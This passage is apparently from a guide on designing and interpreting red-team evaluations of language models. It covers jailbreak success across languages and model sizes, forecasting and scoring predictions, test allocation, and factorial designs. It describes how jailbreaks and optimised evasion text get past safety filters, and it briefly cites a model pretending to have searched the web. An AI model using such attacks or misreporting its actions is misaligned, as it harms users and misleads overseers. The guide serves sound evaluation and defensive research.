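The strongest attack in that test put machine-optimised text in front of the undisguised question. It got 92–100% of exchanges past the filters, while accuracy fell by less than 5%. Text that was better at evading the filters did not reduce accuracy further, so an attacker who can find such text has little reason to accept the loss of accuracy that comes with a cipher.

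## Forming and recording expectations before a test

A prior is the probability someone assigns to a result before seeing any data. "Low-resource languages are weaker" is not yet a prior because it doesn't include a probability or specify an attack. A red team can form a more useful expectation by asking how a variable affects the model, putting a number on the answer and recording it before the test.

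### Questions in place of labels

A tester can ask whether the change affects how much the model understands, how often it complies with what it understands, and how good its answers are, instead of relying on a label such as "low-resource". These effects may depend on the attack. If a small open model gets its requests in Swahili instead of English, it will probably understand less and give worse answers under any attack. It should comply more often with the plain requests it understands, but compliance can't rise much under a jailbreak that already works on most English requests. The tester would then expect Swahili to be riskier on plain requests and English to be riskier under the jailbreak.

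A tester can be fairly confident in predictions about a model's understanding but should be much less sure about its compliance with harmful requests. *DEPART* (Uppadhyay, Kodali and colleagues, 2026) compared the ordinary test scores of seven open models in 63 languages. The models largely agreed on which languages were hard. Features such as script, language family and distance from English explained 79% of the variation between languages on understanding tests and 92% on reasoning tests. None of these tests measured compliance with harmful requests, and Atil and colleagues found that the ranking of languages by unsafe answers was unstable.

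### A prior about two systems

A prior based only on the target's size leaves out the attacker's capability. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, tested more than 600 attacker-target pairs, using 22 attackers and 29 targets. They used four attacks in which one model writes prompts for another, and removed the attackers' refusals so that these would not affect the results. They measured capability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam. Stronger models were better attackers, and attack success fell sharply once the target's score exceeded the attacker's.

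The researchers defined the capability gap between an attacker with score A and a target with score T as

δ = ln[A/(1 − A)] − ln[T/(1 − T)]

For each target, they fitted a straight line between this gap and the log-odds of success. The median line was

ln[ASR/(1 − ASR)] = 1.73 × δ − 0.79

It gives these predictions for some invented scores:

| Attacker's score | Target's score | Gap δ | Predicted ASR |
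|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | +0.81 | 65% |
| 60% | 60% | 0 | 31% |
| 60% | 80% | −0.98 | 8% |
| 80% | 80% | 0 | 31% |

A more capable target is harder to breach for an attacker that scores 60%. But a red team that upgrades its attacker along with the target should see little change. Two teams could therefore disagree about whether newer models are safer because only one upgraded its attacker.

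The curve fitted to Qwen2.5 models also predicted the results for newer closed models from Google and OpenAI fairly well. Four early Llama models were far more robust than their exam scores suggested, probably because of their safety training, but later Llama models followed the general trend. A tester should therefore start with the capability gap and adjust the prediction for what is known about the developer's safety work.

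The predictions also depend on the scoring, since Panfilov and colleagues counted the best of up to 25 attempts and used the most successful of the four attacks for each pair. The predictions don't apply to a fixed prompt that a tester translates, because no attacking model writes it. The researchers also forecast that human red teams will become less effective as models improve. For that forecast, they model a person as an attacker with an exam score of 89.8%, which may be a poor measure of skill at jailbreaking.

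### Writing a prediction down

A prediction that others can check states a direction, a size, the conditions and a probability. For example, a team might give a 60% probability that a certain jailbreak will succeed at least 10 percentage points more often in English than in Swahili, 25% to a gap of less than 10 points in either direction, and 15% to a Swahili lead of at least 10 points. It would also name the 200 requests and the judge, and specify one response per request. Without the threshold, a one-point English lead would confirm the prediction, and the team could change the judge or the number of attempts until the prediction came true if it hadn't stated the conditions.

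The team can also predict the mechanism. If it expects Swahili attacks to fail more often because the model understands Swahili poorly, and it counts deflections separately, as in *TukaBench*, it could predict that most failed Swahili attacks will end in deflections. If English turns out riskier but most failed Swahili attacks end in refusals, the team predicted the direction correctly but got the mechanism wrong.

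Preregistration means putting the hypotheses and analysis plan in a time-stamped record before collecting the data. It lets readers see which analyses the team planned and which it thought of afterwards, though it doesn't make predictions more accurate. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) goes further by committing to test models that don't exist yet. The researchers first tried their protocol on 14 existing models, then registered it on 25 March 2026 with rules for choosing future ones. Six eligible models came out afterwards. The first provided the confirmatory test, and the other five were exploratory. A red team could do the same before a developer's next release, so that nobody could fit the plan to the new model's results.

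### Forecasts checked against results

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used small test sets to forecast failures in sets up to 1,000 times larger. For each request, they estimated the probability p that a response would show the harmful behaviour. They then looked at how the largest p grew with the number of requests. In their model, each tenfold increase in requests divides −ln of the largest p by the same factor.

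Suppose the riskiest of 100 requests has p = 0.1% and the riskiest of 1,000 has p = 1%. Then −ln p falls by a factor of 1.5, from 6.9 to 4.6. Dividing −ln p by 1.5 again gives a forecast of p = 4.6% for the riskiest of 10,000 requests, and a third division gives 13% for the riskiest of 100,000. The researchers fitted the trend to the ten highest values in each small set.

Of the misuse forecasts from 900 requests to 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the set sizes tested, 72% of forecasts of the highest probability were that close. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. The forecasts assume that the larger set contains the same kinds of request as the smaller one, so a forecast from English requests can't be extended to Telugu, or to an attacker who adapts to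 the model's answers.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) gave a new model the openings of old ChatGPT conversations and counted how often it misbehaved. For GPT-5.4, they preregistered the hypothesis that these counts would predict the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in real use better than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue. The results did not support this hypothesis. The method did better on larger changes. Among kinds of forbidden content whose rate changed by at least 1.5-fold, it predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a baseline that used deliberately difficult prompts.

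Their largest error was in predicting how often the model would use its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations and found 35.2, about 21 times as many. They also disclose that they changed their method after GPT-5.4's release but before looking at the results they were trying to predict. This disclosure lets readers judge how far the forecasts were made in advance.

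### Scoring the forecasts

The Brier score measures how close a set of probabilities came to what happened. For N forecasts, where pᵢ is the stated probability and yᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, it is

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. The table compares forecasts that a gradient will run in the expected direction:

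| Stated probability | Score if it does | Score if it doesn't | Average if it does in 7 of 10 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.22 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A wrong forecast made at 90% confidence receives more than twice the penalty of a wrong forecast made at 60%. A forecaster who always says 90% but is right in only seven of ten tests scores no better than one who always says 50%. Saying 90% scores better than saying 60% only if the expected direction occurs more than 75% of the time.

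Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, used the Brier score, where lower is better, to compare ways of predicting whether fine-tuning would make a model misbehave. Leading models did poorly when asked for a single overall probability. A forecaster that split the question into four factors, including how common the failure usually was and how strongly the training data encouraged it, scored 0.134. The failures occurred in only about 22% of the test cases, so always forecasting 22% would score about 0.17. This makes 0.134 less impressive than it seems when compared with 0.25, the score for always forecasting 50%.

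Splitting the question also accounted for only part of the advantage. When GPT-5.6 Sol received the same four factors, it ranked the cases almost as well as the best forecaster, but its probabilities were less accurate, scoring 0.206. The best forecaster had learned from past results how much weight to give each factor. A red team that reasons about understanding, compliance and answer quality would likewise need a record of its past forecasts and their results to learn whether outcomes it gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time.

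### Updating on one result

Suppose a red team plans to test a new model under a jailbreak in English and Telugu. It gives a 30% probability to a reversal, meaning that the jailbreak succeeds more often in English. It runs the English test first and finds a success rate above 50%. Bayes' rule gives the new odds of a reversal:

new odds = old odds × P(evidence if reversed) / P(evidence if not reversed)

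The results of Atil and colleagues provide rough values for the two probabilities. Their 24 comparisons of English and Telugu under a jailbreak included 15 reversals. The English rate was above 50% in 13 of those 15 and in three of the other nine comparisons, so the ratio is (13/15) / (3/9) = 2.6. This raises the odds from 0.30/0.70 = 0.43 to 1.11, which is a probability of 53%.

The ratio is a rough estimate. If it were 1.5 instead of 2.6, the probability would rise only to 39%. The team should also have based its original 30% on other evidence, because using the same comparisons for both steps would count them twice.

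This result should change the team's belief about a different jailbreak much less. Let s be the probability that the direction is the same under both jailbreaks because they share a cause. If they don't share one, the first jailbreak provides no information about the second, and the probability for the second stays at 30%. Then

P(reversal under second) = s × P(reversal under first) + (1 − s) × 0.30

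With s = 0.2, raising the probability for the first jailbreak from 30% to 53% raises the probability for the second only from 30% to about 35%. Even if a full test raised the first probability to 100%, the second would be only 44%.

Atil and colleagues' HarmBench results suggest that the link can be weak. Three of the six models (50%) showed a reversal under the instruction jailbreak, compared with three of the five (60%) that showed one under the logic jailbreak. The latter figure becomes three of four if we leave out GPT-4o, whose gap under the logic jailbreak was small. Six models are too few to estimate s well.

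Results from plain requests can lead testers to expect the opposite of what happens with jailbreaks. *Structural Jailbreaks Generalize but Do Not Compound* (2026) tested a jailbreak that raised compliance with general harmful requests from almost nothing to 80–90%. The attack was weaker in a lower-resource language, though a team that had seen low-resource languages weaken a model's refusals might have expected it to be stronger. The paper advises red teams to measure such combinations instead of assuming that weaknesses add up.

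### Borrowing strength across languages

A team that tests many languages with few requests in each has to decide how far to trust each result. It could treat every language separately, which produces extreme estimates by chance, or combine them all, which hides real differences. Partial pooling is a compromise that pulls each language's estimate towards the group average, and pulls hardest where there is least data:

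estimate = w × own rate + (1 − w) × group average

w = V / (V + E)

V is the variance of the true rates between languages, and E is the variance that chance adds to this language's measured rate. Suppose the average ASR is 30% and the true rates have a standard deviation of 10 points, so V = 0.01. If an attack succeeds on 12 of 20 requests in one language, the measured rate is 60%, E is about 0.012 and w is 0.45, so the estimate is 44%. If it succeeds on 240 of 400 requests, the measured rate is still 60%, but w rises to 0.94 and the estimate is 58%.

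The statistical model that Uppadhyay and colleagues fitted to their seven models and 63 languages works this way. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a trial of whether language models help beginners with laboratory work, compared separate and partially pooled analyses of five tasks and used a partially pooled one because it predicted held-out data better.

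Partial pooling can also hide a reversal. If most models are safer in English and Grok is not, an analysis that assumes one typical language gap will pull its estimate of Grok's gap towards the others, especially if the team has tested Grok on only a few requests. The analysis should therefore let the language gap vary by model and by attack. Such combinations can matter even for ordinary ability. On reasoning tests, Uppadhyay and colleagues found that the combination of model and test accounted for 46.3% of the variation in scores, more than the choice of model alone.

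### How well experts predict results

In *Predicting Experimental Results*, DellaVigna and Pope (2018) asked academic experts and non-experts to forecast the effects of 15 incentives on how hard people worked at a simple task. The experts' average forecast was close to the results and beat 96% of the individual forecasts. Citations, academic rank and experience with similar experiments did not correlate with accuracy. A red team therefore has reason to average several people's independent forecasts instead of relying on the most senior person. The experts did better than the non-experts overall, but not at ranking the incentives from least to most effective, which is the kind of judgement a risk gradient requires.

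Jailbreaks may be harder to predict than the task DellaVigna and Pope studied. In a follow-up described by Chicago Booth, a business school, they changed the participants and the task, and the results stayed similar. But in jailbreak tests, changing the attack can reverse the risk ranking of two languages.

AI safety researchers have had mixed success predicting the results of their own field's experiments. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) asked researchers to predict the main results of six experiments. Of the predictions, 39.8% were fully right, 27.6% were partly right and 32.6% were wrong.

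Another case shows why forecasts need a written record. Researchers found that training a model on a narrow fault, such as writing insecure code, could make it behave badly in unrelated conversations, which is known as emergent misalignment. Before publishing, they surveyed other researchers, whose responses showed that the result was highly unexpected, according to *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*. *On Emergent Misalignment* reports that a number of people replied on Twitter that everyone had expected it. Some of them may have, but without dated forecasts, nobody can distinguish them from people who found the result obvious only after reading it.

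### Are published reversals typical?

Any prior based on published studies has a further problem, which is that researchers may be more likely to publish a surprise. Suppose reversals make up a share r of all test results and are m times as likely as other results to be published. Their share of the published results is then

published share = m × r / (m × r + 1 − r)

If 10% of tests produce a reversal, and a reversal is four times as likely to be published as any other result, reversals make up 31% of the published results. Nobody knows this ratio for jailbreak studies, so the true frequency of reversals can't be calculated from the published results.

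There is general evidence of selective publication. *Dead Science Walking* (2026) cites work from 2010 and 2014 that documented rising rates of positive results across disciplines and linked selective reporting to unpublished null results. According to *Reproducibility* (2025), AI researchers seldom publish negative results, partly because journals reject them, they take time to write up and they attract few citations.

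However, the bias does not necessarily exaggerate reversals. A finding that language makes no difference may be the hardest to publish, and researchers who introduce an attack have an incentive to report high success rates wherever they occur. The finding that models were easier to attack in low-resource languages was itself surprising in 2023, so early studies may have exaggerated the gradient that later ones reversed.

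Studies that report every combination they tested are less exposed to this problem, but the number of reversals in them differs widely. Atil and colleagues' 24 jailbreak comparisons included 15 reversals, while Talokar and colleagues' 18 agent comparisons included only two clear ones. These researchers still chose which models and attacks to test, and the two studies measured different things, so averaging their counts would not give a meaningful overall frequency.

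A red team can avoid part of the bias toward surprising results by recording every prediction and result. Journals do something similar with registered reports, which they accept before the results exist. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) cites a comparison that found positive results were more common in standard psychology papers than in registered reports. A team's complete log doesn't omit results for being unsurprising, but the frequency of reversals in it applies only to the models, languages and attacks the team chose to test.

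## Testing beyond the expected weak points

A red team that tests mostly where it expects failures will find most of its failures there, even if the model is weaker elsewhere. For example, a team that tests jailbreaks on Llama-3.1-8B only in Telugu will find many failures but won't learn that the model is weaker in English.

### The positive test strategy

Psychologists have studied this habit since Wason (1960) published *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*. Wason told 29 psychology students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a rule, and asked them to discover it by proposing other sets of three numbers. After each set, he said whether it followed the rule. The rule was that the numbers increased, but many students guessed something narrower, such as "increasing by two", and tried sets like 6, 8, 10. These sets fitted both the guess and the real rule, so they could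 not show that the guess was wrong. A set like 2, 4, 7 would have shown this, because it fitted only the real rule. Only six students found the rule without first announcing a wrong one. They tried an average of eight sets before answering, while the 22 who began with a wrong answer had tried an average of fewer than four.

Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, called this habit the positive test strategy, which means testing the cases where one expects to find the property of interest. They argued that it is often an efficient way to find one's own mistakes.

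Suppose that 20 of 200 combinations of language and attack are weak. A tester names 20 combinations as weak but is right about only 12. That leaves eight false alarms among the 20 named combinations and eight missed weak points among the other 180. A thorough test of a named combination has a 40% chance of revealing a mistake, compared with 4.4% for any other combination. In general, if a share p of all combinations is weak and the tester names the right number of them, then

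P(mistake | named as weak) / P(mistake | not named) = (1 − p) / p

The ratio here is 9, so the positive tests are much more informative. But this advantage depends on weak points being rare and on the tester naming about the right number of them. Wason's students named far too few sets because their rules were too narrow. Jailbreaks can make weak points common. Averaged over the six models that Atil and colleagues tested, the instruction jailbreak succeeded more than half the time in all ten languages. If most test conditions are weak, a tester learns more from the ones that are supposed to be safe.

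Positive tests also can reveal false alarms but not missed weak points. Klayman and Ha advise choosing tests according to which mistake does more harm. An employer who mainly fears hiring incompetent people should check the people it hired. With a serious infectious disease, it is more important to check people who tested negative, since some may be ill. A red team's situation is usually closer to the second example, because a missed weakness does more harm than a wasted test.

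Klayman and Ha also describe a later version of Wason's task, in which the experimenters sorted each set of numbers into one of two named categories instead of calling it right or wrong. People still ran positive tests but did much better because they now had two rules to test. A red team could copy this by asking one group to look for weaknesses in low-resource languages and another to look for them in English.

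### Selective labels

Statisticians have a related problem, called selective labels, in which an earlier decision determines which outcomes anyone can observe. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) gives the example of bail, where a judge must release a defendant for the court to find out whether they would fail to return. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) notes that medical researchers have long known of a similar problem, called verification bias. If doctors confirm a diagnosis only in the patients they select for further testing, estimates of diagnostic accuracy can be wrong.

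D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes working for a company that wanted to know whether software could improve its lending decisions. Its records showed whether approved borrowers had repaid, but not whether applicants rejected by loan officers would have, so nobody could tell whether the software was right to favour some of the rejected applicants. An evaluator can still calculate a range by assuming first that all the unseen cases would have turned out well, and then that they would all have turned out badly.

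The same method works for a red team. If it tests a share s of the languages and measures an average ASR of r in them, the average over all the languages lies between

s × r and s × r + (1 − s)

If a team tests three of ten languages and measures a rate of 20%, the average across all ten could be anywhere from 6% to 76%. More attempts in the same three languages would make the 20% more precise, but the range would stay 70 points wide. The team can narrow it only by testing more languages or by assuming something about the untested ones, such as that they follow a risk gradient.

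A red team can test the other languages far more easily than a lender can test rejected applicants. The red team only has to use some of its attempts on those languages, while the lender has to make loans it expects to lose money on.

### How allocation can preserve an error

Even if a team tests every condition at the start, the way it divides its budget can preserve a wrong belief about which condition is weaker. Suppose it makes 900 attempts in condition A, which it believes is weaker, and 100 in condition B. The model's true failure rate (the share of attacks that succeed) is 4% in A and 8% in B, so the team should expect 36 failures in A and 8 in B. Judged by these counts, A looks 4.5 times as bad, although the model fails twice as often per attempt in B.

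The table shows how the team would divide later rounds of 1,000 attempts under three rules, if every count came out exactly as expected:

| Round | All to the condition with more failures (A / B) | In proportion to the last round's failures (A / B) | In proportion to failure rates (A / B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 / 100 | 900 / 100 | 900 / 100 |
| 2 | 1,000 / 0 | 818 / 182 | 333 / 667 |
| 3 | 1,000 / 0 | 692 / 308 | 333 / 667 |
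| 4 | 1,000 / 0 | 529 / 471 | 333 / 667 |
| 5 | 1,000 / 0 | 360 / 640 | 333 / 667 |
| 10 | 1,000 / 0 | 17 / 983 | 333 / 667 |

Under the first rule, the team never tests B again, so the error is permanent. Under the second, each round multiplies the ratio of A's attempts to B's by the ratio of their failure rates, 4% / 8% = 0.5. The ratio of attempts falls from 9 to 4.5, then to 2.25, which corrects the error. But it keeps halving until A gets almost no attempts, although A's failure rate is still half of B's. If the two failure rates were equal, the ratio of attempts would stay at 9 and A would keep producing nine times as many failures as B, which the team could easily mistake for proof that A is worse. The team can avoid both problems by dividing failures by attempts, starting after the first round.

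*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) analysed the same kind of feedback in software that uses crime records to decide where to send police. Officers discover crimes only where they go, and their discoveries influence where the software sends them next. In the simplest version of the paper's model, an officer chooses between two areas, picking each with probability proportional to the number of crimes recorded there so far.

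If both areas have the same crime rate, the officer's long-run division of time is random and depends on the starting records. In the red-team example with a 4% failure rate in both conditions, the starting counts would be 36 and 4, and A's share of attempts would average 90% however long the testing went on. If the areas have different rates, even 10% and 11%, the officer ends up spending all the time in the area with the higher rate.

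Ensign and colleagues also simulated police patrols in the two areas of Oakland, California, with the most recorded drug incidents, which had 609 and 379. Estimates of actual drug use implied that the first area should get 56.7% of the patrols, but in the simulation it eventually got all of them. Adding crimes reported by residents, which don't depend on where officers go, reduced the error but did not eliminate it.

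Their solution is to discount discoveries in places that officers visit often. If 90% of patrols go to one area, the software ignores 90% of the crimes that officers discover there. In the simulations, this brought patrols close to the right proportions. A similar correction is to divide each count by the share of visits. For the red team, this gives 36 / 0.9 = 40 for A and 8 / 0.1 = 80 for B, which is the correct ratio of 1 to 2. The discount relies on officers being equally good at discovering crime in both areas, much as a red team's comparison relies on the judge making similar errors in both conditions.

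The parallel with the policing software is closest when a red team records its failures but not how many attempts it made in each condition. A team that records its attempts can calculate failure rates, which the software did not do. But even correctly calculated rates are unreliable for conditions with too few attempts.

### What a clean result can hide

As in best-of-K scoring, the probability that n independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)^n, where p is each attempt's probability of success. With p = 8%, a team that made only 20 attempts in B, the more dangerous condition, would have a 19% chance of seeing no successes. It would need 36 attempts for a 95% chance of at least one.

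The same formula shows how high the true rate could be after a clean result. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 gives the 95% upper limit:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For larger n, the limit is roughly 3/n. After 20 attempts with no failures, it is about 14%, more than three times A's failure rate. It falls to about 5% after 60 such attempts and 1% after 300.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, measures how much a clean result should change someone's mind. To compare a higher possible rate p₁ with a lower one p₀, the tester multiplies the odds in favour of p₁ by

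[(1 − p₁) / (1 − p₀)]^n

Suppose a team thinks B's rate is equally likely to be 8% or 4%. Twenty clean attempts multiply the odds of 8% by 0.43, which still leaves a 30% probability that B's rate is 8%.

A clean result is weaker evidence when the harm is rarer. Kaur calculates that 520 clean prompts multiply the odds of a 1% rate against a 0.5% rate by about 0.07, which is strong evidence for the lower rate. For 0.1% against 0.05%, the multiplier is 0.77, so the same result is weak evidence. With a limit of 100,000 prompts, no clean result could halve the odds of a rate below about 0.0014% against a rate half as high.

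The quality of the attack matters as well as the number of attempts. Kaur compares two methods that would each succeed 90% of the time on an unsafe model. On a safe model, the first would succeed 10% of the time and the second 85%. Kaur shows that one failed attempt by the first method is stronger evidence that a model is safe than five failed attempts by the second. A high ASR alone therefore doesn't make an attack good for telling safe conditions from unsafe ones.

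These calculations require a clear count of independent attempts, and 20 small variations on one prompt aren't 20 independent attempts. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined zero or near-zero results that AI developers had published. OpenAI's came from repeated runs of a single task, Anthropic's counted tasks that the model had 30 chances to complete, and Google's gave 5 to 30 attempts, depending on the challenge. Readers can't put any of these counts directly into the formula. If a developer reports 0% without a count, readers can't calculate an upper limit.

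### Four ways to spread the tests

Suppose a team has 1,000 attempts to spread over 40 combinations of ten languages and four attacks. The simplest safeguard is to reserve a fixed share of the attempts, say 20%, and choose the combination for each of those at random. The team can use the other 800 wherever it likes. The 200 random attempts give an unbiased estimate of the average failure rate over all 40 combinations, which the 800 can't provide because the team chose where to make them.

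Setting aside some attempts for random testing only slightly reduces the number of failures a team expects to find. In the two-condition example, if the team already knows that B is worse, it expects 80 failures from making all 1,000 attempts in B. If it makes 800 attempts in B and divides the other 200 equally between A and B, it expects 76. But when there are many combinations, each gets few random attempts. With 40 combinations and about five attempts in each, the tests would find no failure in a particular combination with an 8% failure rate about two-thirds of the time. There is also a 23% chance that at least one combination gets no random attempts.

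Stratified sampling prevents such gaps by giving each combination a set number of attempts. Five attempts per combination would still miss an 8% failure rate about two-thirds of the time, and 36 per combination would take 1,440 attempts, more than the whole budget. The team could save attempts by grouping languages, for example by resource level, but this can hide differences within a group, such as the one between Bengali and Telugu under the instruction jailbreak. The team would also have to keep the attacks separate, because averaging a language's results over several attacks can hide a crossing.

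Bandit methods adjust the division as results come in. They are named after slot machines ("one-armed bandits"), where a gambler must choose between playing the machine that has paid best so far and learning more about the others. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) relates this problem to selective labels, since in both one sees only the outcome of the chosen action.

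In one such method, Thompson sampling, the team keeps a probability distribution for each condition's failure rate. Before every attempt, it draws a random value from each distribution and tests the condition with the highest value. If the team started with no strong belief about either rate, then saw 36 failures in 900 attempts in A and 8 in 100 in B, it would make about 97% of its next attempts in B. If B had instead produced no failures in 20 attempts, a team that followed the raw rates would stop testing B. A team using Thompson sampling would still choose B about four times in ten, because 20 attempts leave so much uncertainty about its failure rate.

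A team using this method finds many failures while it learns, but it has to judge each response, or small batch of responses, before choosing the next attempt. It also ends up with poor estimates for the conditions that seem safe, so it can't say with much confidence how much safer they are. Judging errors can also skew later attempts. If the judge wrongly counts incoherent Telugu replies as successes, for example, the team will send more and more attempts to Telugu. Finding the same weakness 50 times counts as 50 successes unless the team scores repeats differently.

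Quality-diversity search avoids repetition by looking for the best attack of each kind. *Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) used a grid of ten types of harm and ten styles of attack. Each of the 100 cells holds the most effective prompt found so far. At every step, the program picks an existing prompt and a different cell, favouring cells whose prompts are still weak. One language model rewrites the prompt to suit the new cell, the target model answers, and a judge model decides whether the new prompt should replace the one already in that cell. A filter discards rewritten prompts that are too similar to the originals.

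After 2,000 steps, about 92% of the prompts in the grid succeeded against Llama 2-chat 7B and Llama 3-Instruct 8B. Without the similarity filter, the rate rose to 99%, but the prompts were much more alike because the program reused effective ones in several cells. Ranking the two versions by ASR would therefore favor the one that explored less.

The search takes much more compute than a fixed set of prompts, because each step involves several calls to language models. It also covers only the categories the researchers choose. Their safety grid had no separate axis for language, so it could not have mapped a language gradient. Results from one model don't always carry over to another. Prompts found against Llama 2 succeeded 64% of the time on Mistral 7B, while prompts found against Mistral succeeded only 1% of the time on Llama 2. A team that searched only Mistral, the easier model to attack,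 would have learned very little about Llama 2.

Such a search keeps only the best prompt in each cell, so its success rate isn't the failure rate of a typical attempt and can hide a risk gradient. Samvelyan and colleagues reached success rates of at least 90% on Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, which leaves little room for a size effect. In a separate cybersecurity test on two Llama 2 and two CodeLlama models, an automated scorer counted every prompt as successful. Human experts put the rate at 94% for the 7B Llama 2 model and 80% for the 70B one, and at 92% and 80% for the small and large CodeLlama models. By these human ratings, which came from a single run per model, the larger model was harder to attack in both families.

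### When to concentrate

A team with few attempts has good reason to concentrate on the expected weak points when the harm is severe. Suppose it has 100 attempts and is 80% sure that B fails 8% of the time and A 4%, rather than the reverse. Testing only B would find 7.2 failures on average, compared with 6 for an even split. If the team's only goal is to find as many failures as possible in this one round, concentrating on B is better whenever the team is more than 50% sure that B is the weaker point.

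Spreading the tests helps only if the team uses what it learns in later testing. In this example, an even split finds an average of 1.2 fewer failures than testing only the expected weak point. Knowing for certain which condition was worse would help the team find an average of 0.8 more failures in every 100 later attempts. Even if the first 100 attempts settled the question, the team would need at least 150 later attempts to make up the difference. In practice it would need more, because 50 attempts in each condition are often too few to distinguish a 4% failure rate from an 8% one.

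Concentrating tests on the expected weak points also makes sense if a single failure, such as one confirmed set of weapons instructions, would be enough to delay a release. The developer then needs to know whether the model can produce those instructions at all. As Kaur points out, one reproducible failure shows that it can, but a clean result is almost no evidence that it can't if such failures are rare. The team should therefore use its strongest attacks where it thinks they are most likely to work. If it finds nothing, it still can't say that the untested conditions are safe.

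A team needs broad coverage to claim that a model is safe in every supported language, or that one language is riskier than another. Stratified tests suit these claims best because they provide a known number of attempts in each condition. Bandit methods are better when the team will test the same model over many rounds and mainly wants to find and fix failures. Quality-diversity search helps find different kinds of attack, which the team can then run the same number of times in each condition to measure failure rates.

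Teams that test successive releases should keep choosing some tests at random, even when earlier results seem to have established which conditions are riskiest. A new model may understand languages or disguised prompts that the old one did not, and without random tests the team would have no recent results from the conditions it no longer targets. If the team has recorded a prediction that those conditions are safe, the random tests also check that prediction.

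## Designing an evaluation that can detect a reversal

A red team needs a planned comparison to show that a risk ordering reverses, though testing widely can turn up unexpected weaknesses. Suppose a team wants to know whether jailbreaks change which languages are riskiest, and whether the answer depends on model size. It chooses English, Turkish and Swahili as its high-, medium- and low-resource languages. It tests three models from one family, with 1, 8 and 70 billion parameters, on plain and jailbroken requests. Language, model size and prompt type are the factors of this experiment, and each combination of their values is a cell.

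Three model sizes are better than two because risk can rise and then fall. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) varied how much computing power a model used to reason before it answered. In some of their mathematics tests, attacks succeeded more often as computing power increased, then less often as it increased further. Testing only the lowest and highest settings would have missed the peak.

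### Why the factors have to be crossed

An evaluation that starts with plain English requests to the smallest model and changes one factor at a time can miss a reversal, because it never tests the changes in combination. It takes only six cells, but none of them contains a jailbroken request in Swahili. The lecture notes *Multi-Factor Experiments* give the example of a farmer who picks the best fertiliser using one variety of corn, then tries other varieties with only that fertiliser, and so never finds out whether the varieties respond differently to fertiliser.

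Changing one factor at a time can give a badly wrong estimate of the factors' combined effect, as Atil and colleagues' results for Llama-3.1-8B show. Such a test would have given success rates of 6.0% for plain English, 50.0% for plain Telugu and 94.5% for jailbroken English. If the effects of language and jailbreaking added up on the log-odds scale, jailbroken Telugu would reach 99.6%, but the measured rate was 60.0%.

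A fully crossed design tests every combination, which here means 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 cells. The team can then compare the language gap on plain requests with the gap on jailbroken requests at each model size. Each response also counts towards the comparisons of language, size and prompt type. *MMJailBench* (2026), a safety test for models that process images, uses this approach on a larger scale, crossing 272 harmful intents with six ways of framing the request, five kinds of image and two ways of presenting the instruction, for 16,320 cases.

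### What smaller designs give up

Fractional designs save money by running a balanced selection of the cells. The saving comes from aliasing, which means that some effects become impossible to tell apart. Suppose the team drops Turkish and the 8B model, leaving eight cells, and runs only four of them. In this invented example, language makes no difference at all:

| Model and prompt | True rate in English | True rate in Swahili | Language the team tests |
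|---|---|---|---|
| Small, plain | 30% | 30% | Swahili |
| Large, plain | 10% | 10% | English |
| Small, jailbreak | 60% | 60% | English |
| Large, jailbreak | 40% | 40% | Swahili |

The team would find Swahili riskier than English on plain requests (30% versus 10%) and English riskier than Swahili under jailbreak (60% versus 40%). This apparent reversal would come entirely from model size. Collecting more responses in the same four cells would make the estimates more precise without removing the confound.

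Testing only a fraction of the combinations works better with more factors. Sengupta (2026), in *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?*, tested five changes to the design and training of a small language model, using 16 of the 32 possible combinations. In this resolution V design, the effects of single factors and pairs of factors are not aliased with one another, but each pair's effect is aliased with the joint effect of the other three factors. Sengupta ran each of the 16 combinations twice, which measures the noise but can't separate aliased effects. One change reduced the model's prediction error when added alone to the basic model, but made almost no difference on average across the tested combinations.

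A red team can't safely assume that three-factor effects are small. In Atil and colleagues' results, plain requests were riskier in Telugu than in English on both Llama-3.1 models, by 44 points at 8B and 36 at 70B. Under the instruction jailbreak, Telugu was 34.5 points safer than English at 8B but 34 points riskier at 70B. The jailbreak reversed the language gap at only one model size, which is a three-factor interaction. A design that didn't estimate such interactions could have missed the reversal or attributed it to the wrong cause.

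Covering arrays come from software testing and guarantee only that every combination of a chosen number of factors appears at least once. NIST, the US standards institute, reports in *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* that one or two factors caused most of the software failures it studied, and that all or nearly all involved no more than six. Kuhn's *Combinatorial Testing* gives the example of a pizza-ordering system with 184,320 possible orders, where 32 tests cover every pair of choices and 150 cover every set of three.

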